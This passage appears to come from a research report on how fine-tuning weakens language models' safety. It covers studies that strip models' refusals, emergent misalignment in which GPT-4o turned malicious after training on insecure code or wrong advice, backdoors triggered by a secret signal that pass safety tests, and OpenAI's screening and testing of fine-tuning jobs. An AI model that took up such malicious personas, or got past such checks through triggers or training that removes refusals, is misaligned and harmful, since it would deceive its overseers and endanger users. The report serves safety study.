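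The optimistic result is strongest for small models and plainly worded requests. On a collection of disguised harmful requests, better settings only cut Llama 2's rate from 57.5% to 48.9%, and averaging the weights cut it to 37.3%. (Llama 2 may have answered many of these before any fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how much of the remainder is new damage.)

Guo and colleagues got their 75.4% unsafe rate by training at a learning rate that Kim and colleagues had found destructive. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged much more than refusals. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With LoRA, the unsafe rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but rose to 44.8% after 5,000. The MMLU score was still 65.3%, so the model lost many of its refusals while keeping most of its general ability. Qwen's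 unsafe rate was much lower, at 9.1%.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why simple precautions might fail during longer training. Updates that at first avoid the weights most important for safety can later curve towards them. If three conditions hold, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

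The two sides mostly describe different cases. Qi and colleagues showed that harmless data can weaken safety under settings that people actually use, and Kim and colleagues showed that better settings prevent most of this loss for some models and datasets. Kim and colleagues did not test openly harmful examples, so their results don't show whether better settings would stop someone who sets out to remove refusals. The two sides disagree mainly about how much loss remains after careful training on a large file. Kim and colleagues measured 3.7% with LoRA on Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples, far below Guo and colleagues' 44.8%, but they used a different model and different test requests.

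A customer can also reduce the loss of safety by adding a safety prompt only after fine-tuning. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on school maths problems and tested it on 400 harmful requests chosen to be difficult. With a system prompt telling it to be safe, the original model fully complied with 0.75% of them. The fine-tuned model complied with 27.0% when the same prompt was used in both training and testing, but with only 4.5% when the prompt was left out of training and added afterwards. Accuracy on the maths problems was almost the same. The researchers suspected that a model is most likely to show behaviour learned in training when a request has the same format as the training examples, but said that they understood the effect poorly. An honest company can use this method at no extra cost, but nothing in it stops a dishonest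 one from leaving out the safety prompt.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause problems other than lost refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they trained it on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They called this emergent misalignment. A control dataset in which the insecure code served an educational purpose did not have this broad effect, so insecure code alone can't explain it.

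At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted as misaligned only answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct advice did. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which is a problem for anyone screening the data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

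The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so it can't simply be a loss of refusals. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that mattered most responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model imitate villains more, including their other behavior.

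This feature could help detect misalignment. Its rise in activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Visible misalignment began at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and finding an unknown kind would be harder.

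The effect was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1% after 35 updates of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

Later work makes emergent misalignment look less universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on both insecure and secure code and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models showed none. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that 40 examples sharply reduced misalignment in one case, but the result depended heavily on the dataset. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar persona features in four open-weight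 models, and strengthening one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The newest models studied are among the eight in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which include Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026. All of these studies used open-weight models, so they don't show how the strongest closed models would respond.

### Auditing the data and the model together

Some training data can get past example-by-example screening because each example is harmless on its own and the harm comes from what the examples teach together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor that examined the whole fine-tuning job. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests adapted to what it noticed in the data. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to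 10.

The researchers built eight harmful models and five benign ones through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. All the harmful training files had passed content moderation, including Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Each model went through 20 audits. The auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1% when it had every tool available. It caught 23.1% with only the training file and 19.4% with only a standard safety test of the finished model. Much of the gain came from combining the file with testing, since the auditor could use the file to decide what to test for.

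An attacker would still get through almost half the time, and could try again. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were 100 audits of benign models, so 1% means a single false alarm, and five models can't represent everything that honest customers upload. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection dropped to 6.2% with the full set of tools, although it was 45.3% with a smaller set.

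Some of the high scores for benign models were arguably correct. One of the five had been trained on Alpaca, which can unintentionally weaken refusals. The study counts flagging that model as a false alarm, but a provider that wants to preserve safety would have reason to act on it, even if the customer had done nothing wrong.

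## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI tests finished models, then closes fine-tuning

OpenAI had planned to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023, but in November it opened only an experimental programme. It explained that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning made it meaningfully better than the original model. OpenAI mentioned safety only as a condition for wider access, saying that developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo could apply as the "quality and safety" of GPT-4 fine-tuning improved. At about the same time, Zhan and colleagues were showing OpenAI that fine-tuning on 340 examples removed most of GPT-4's refusals, which gave the company a safety reason to hold back that it didn't cite.

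A month after Qi and colleagues published their results, OpenAI cut the input price for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by three quarters and announced no new fine-tuning safeguard with the cut.

On 20 August 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a newer model, to every paying developer. Training cost $25 per million tokens, compared with $90 for GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. In a safety passage about as short as the one from 2023, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) said that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored their use to make sure that applications followed its usage policies. A year earlier OpenAI had promised only to check the training data. The 2024 passage did not mention data screening, although customers' complaints show that OpenAI was still rejecting files.

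### The finished-model check

OpenAI describes the check in its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. When training ends, the company tests the new model in 13 categories. Eight cover mostly the same content as the original Moderation API: two each for hate, self-harm and sexual content, one for threatening harassment and one for violence. The other five are illicit acts, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data.

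The category for illicit acts covers instructions for committing them, so the test should catch a model that has started to help with fraud. The original Moderation API did not cover fraud. Some of the other definitions are less informative. For example, OpenAI defines the "advice" category as advice or guidance that violates its policies, so a customer can't tell from the definition what the test contains.

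If a model's test answers fall below the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and sends the customer a message naming the failed categories. The customer can then add training examples in those areas and try again. OpenAI suggests looking for ideas in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It also advises customers to run their own tests, since its check may not cover every risk in their application.

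Unlike data screening, this check can catch a model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the training file looked harmless. How well it works depends on details OpenAI has not published, including the thresholds, the number of test requests and how it scores the answers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would have passed after training on Alpaca. Lyu and colleagues found that the choice of system prompt matters too, and OpenAI doesn't state which prompt it uses in its tests.

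Qi and colleagues showed that a model can also pass the test if it is trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret signal. In 2025, Egler and colleagues could question all eight harmful models they had built through OpenAI's API, which suggests that the models had passed the finished-model check.

The remaining safeguard is monitoring how models are used, which OpenAI has described in detail only for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company tests all fine-tuned models. It also explains that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and can cut off a customer who keeps sending dangerous ones. Fine-tuning can't remove this kind of safeguard, because the monitoring happens outside the model. But the guide offers supervised fine-tuning only for three models in the older GPT-4.1 family.

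### One job from upload to release

In February 2026, a developer posted the log of a failed GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuning job in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The job went as follows.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 15:31:07 | The developer creates the job, and OpenAI's system starts validating the files |
| 15:31:14 | Validation ends and the job joins the queue |
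| 15:31:17 | Training starts |
| 16:18:34 | The fine-tuned model is ready, and OpenAI's system starts testing it against the usage policies |
| 16:29:37 | Second attempt at a test called refusals_v3, after an internal error |
| 16:59:38 | Third attempt, after another internal error |

After the third attempt the job failed. Had the model passed, the developer could have started sending it requests straight away.

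The log has no separate entry for data screening. Screening may be part of validation, but in another log, from *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, validation took less than a second. That seems too fast for a model like GPT-4 to read a whole training file, so OpenAI may have screened the file when the customer uploaded it, or used a much smaller classifier.

Judging by its name, refusals_v3 is at least the third version of a test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Nothing indicated that this model had failed the test. Other customers reported the same error with different data, and the problem stopped when the testing service recovered but later returned. So OpenAI's system apparently holds a model back both when the model does badly and when the test itself breaks down, a cautious choice that delays honest customers.

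By early 2026 OpenAI had gone well beyond its 2023 promise to detect unsafe data. It rejected unsafe files before training, tested the model afterwards, and withheld any model that didn't pass.

### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and runs its own checks when customers fine-tune them there. Before training starts, Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. Microsoft then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* cites the advanced capabilities of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as the reason for the extra steps.

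Microsoft uses the same order as OpenAI, and its data check has the same gap as the early Moderation API because its four categories don't include fraud or other illicit advice. Microsoft seems to give customers more help when it rejects a file. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) quotes an error message that listed violence as the problem and had a heading for the harmful lines of the file. OpenAI's message for a rejected file included neither the category nor the lines.

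### Rejected files and rejected models

Many customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the data screen blocked harmless files. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported in 2025 that OpenAI had refused a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though the same file had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble. The developer had also run every example through the public Moderation API, which flagged nothing even at a threshold of 0.001, a setting that should flag almost anything suspicious.

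The researcher studying political discourse had the same experience with GPT-4o mini. OpenAI seems to have introduced a stricter screen for newer models and left GPT-3.5 Turbo with a looser one. This makes some sense, because the newer models were more capable. But if OpenAI did this, GPT-3.5 Turbo was still getting the looser screen two years after Qi and colleagues removed its refusals.

When the political researcher asked for help, OpenAI's support staff recommended checking the data with the Moderation API and removing whatever it flagged. But this public tool did not reliably predict the results of OpenAI's private screening. One customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* removed every example that the tool flagged in any category, and OpenAI still rejected the remaining 6% of the file. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*,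 had some files accepted even though they contained flagged examples.

Political material seems to have been especially hard to train on. The researcher tried again with SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets that academics use to test whether software can identify a writer's position, and OpenAI rejected that too. Someone else could not train on election campaign emails. Political campaigning was one of the prohibited uses in Qi and colleagues' test, so a screen based on the usage policies might well block campaign emails. The reason for rejecting the tweets is less clear, since a model can label political opinions without producing any.

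Customers were most annoyed at having to guess which examples were causing the problem. One customer, who wrote *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, was testing examples one by one to find the line at fault. OpenAI may have withheld the details on purpose, because a list of offending lines would also show an attacker what to change. But an attacker can also find those lines by trial and error, and has more patience for it than a company trying to release a product.

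Customers also complained about the finished-model check. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer described retraining GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with identical settings. The new model failed although the earlier one had passed and the data was questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying, so the fault was probably in the check.

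In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer complained that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment. The training data was meant to teach the model a specialised programming language and, according to the developer, didn't contain a single negative word. Someone replied with an apology and asked the developer to submit a support request. The developer later reported that, according to OpenAI's automated support, there was no charge because the job had failed.

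The two checks can also conflict. A customer whose model fails on refusals might add safety examples to the training file, as Qi and colleagues did. One forum member warned that the data screen may then reject the file because those examples contain harmful requests. OpenAI could avoid this by adding safety examples itself after screening.

This evidence doesn't give an error rate, because people whose jobs go through don't post about it, outsiders can't inspect the rejected files, and customers may be wrong when they call a dataset clean. The complaints do show that the screen had changed since it let through all of Qi and colleagues' files, but not how many harmful files it stopped or how many honest customers gave up.

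### The closing

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding the service down. OpenAI set out three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new jobs.

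Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. According to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, those were the only models with fine-tuning left after the October shutdowns. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will therefore have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity, as it does in some cases.

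Customers learned of the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. OpenAI's policy commits it to giving at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI has not said that any such concern applied.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It listed the ordinary GPT-5.4 mini as the recommended replacement for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI said it aimed to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. By mid-November it had removed the fine-tuned models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which strongly suggests that the shutdown went ahead.

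OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing fine-tuning as a whole. It told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Neither the passages Sawers quotes nor the published timeline mentions safety.

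The explanation is plausible, since a good model now needs only a prompt to handle the uses OpenAI advertised in 2023. Some developers suspected other motives, such as a shortage of computing power. Running two safety checks and answering complaints about them must also have taken resources, but there is no evidence that this affected the decision.

Customers who still want fine-tuning have other options. Sawers notes that Google continued to offer it for Gemini and that Amazon did so for Anthropic's Claude. Customers can also download and fine-tune open-weight models, including OpenAI's own.

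### Worst-case tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The company would have no control over how people fine-tuned them, so before the release it did its own harmful fine-tuning of the larger model.

OpenAI assumed a capable adversary who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly 0%, while its general ability held up.

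The company then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing risks of severe harm. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because it thought a little more training was unlikely to make much difference there. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist tasks and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests to break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

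OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below its "High" level in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same. The fine-tuned model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

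The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. Judging the risk by the released model's refusals would therefore have greatly underestimated it.

OpenAI also examined how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version generally scored higher than these models, but OpenAI had not fine-tuned them in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what they could do. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities without advancing the frontier, and these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

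The tests leave out most of the harms that OpenAI's fine-tuning checks were meant to catch. The 13 categories cover harms such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and help with fraud, which don't require expert knowledge of biology. OpenAI had set out to preserve GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but it assumed that a determined user would remove those of gpt-oss, and released that model because it judged the remaining severe risks to be small.
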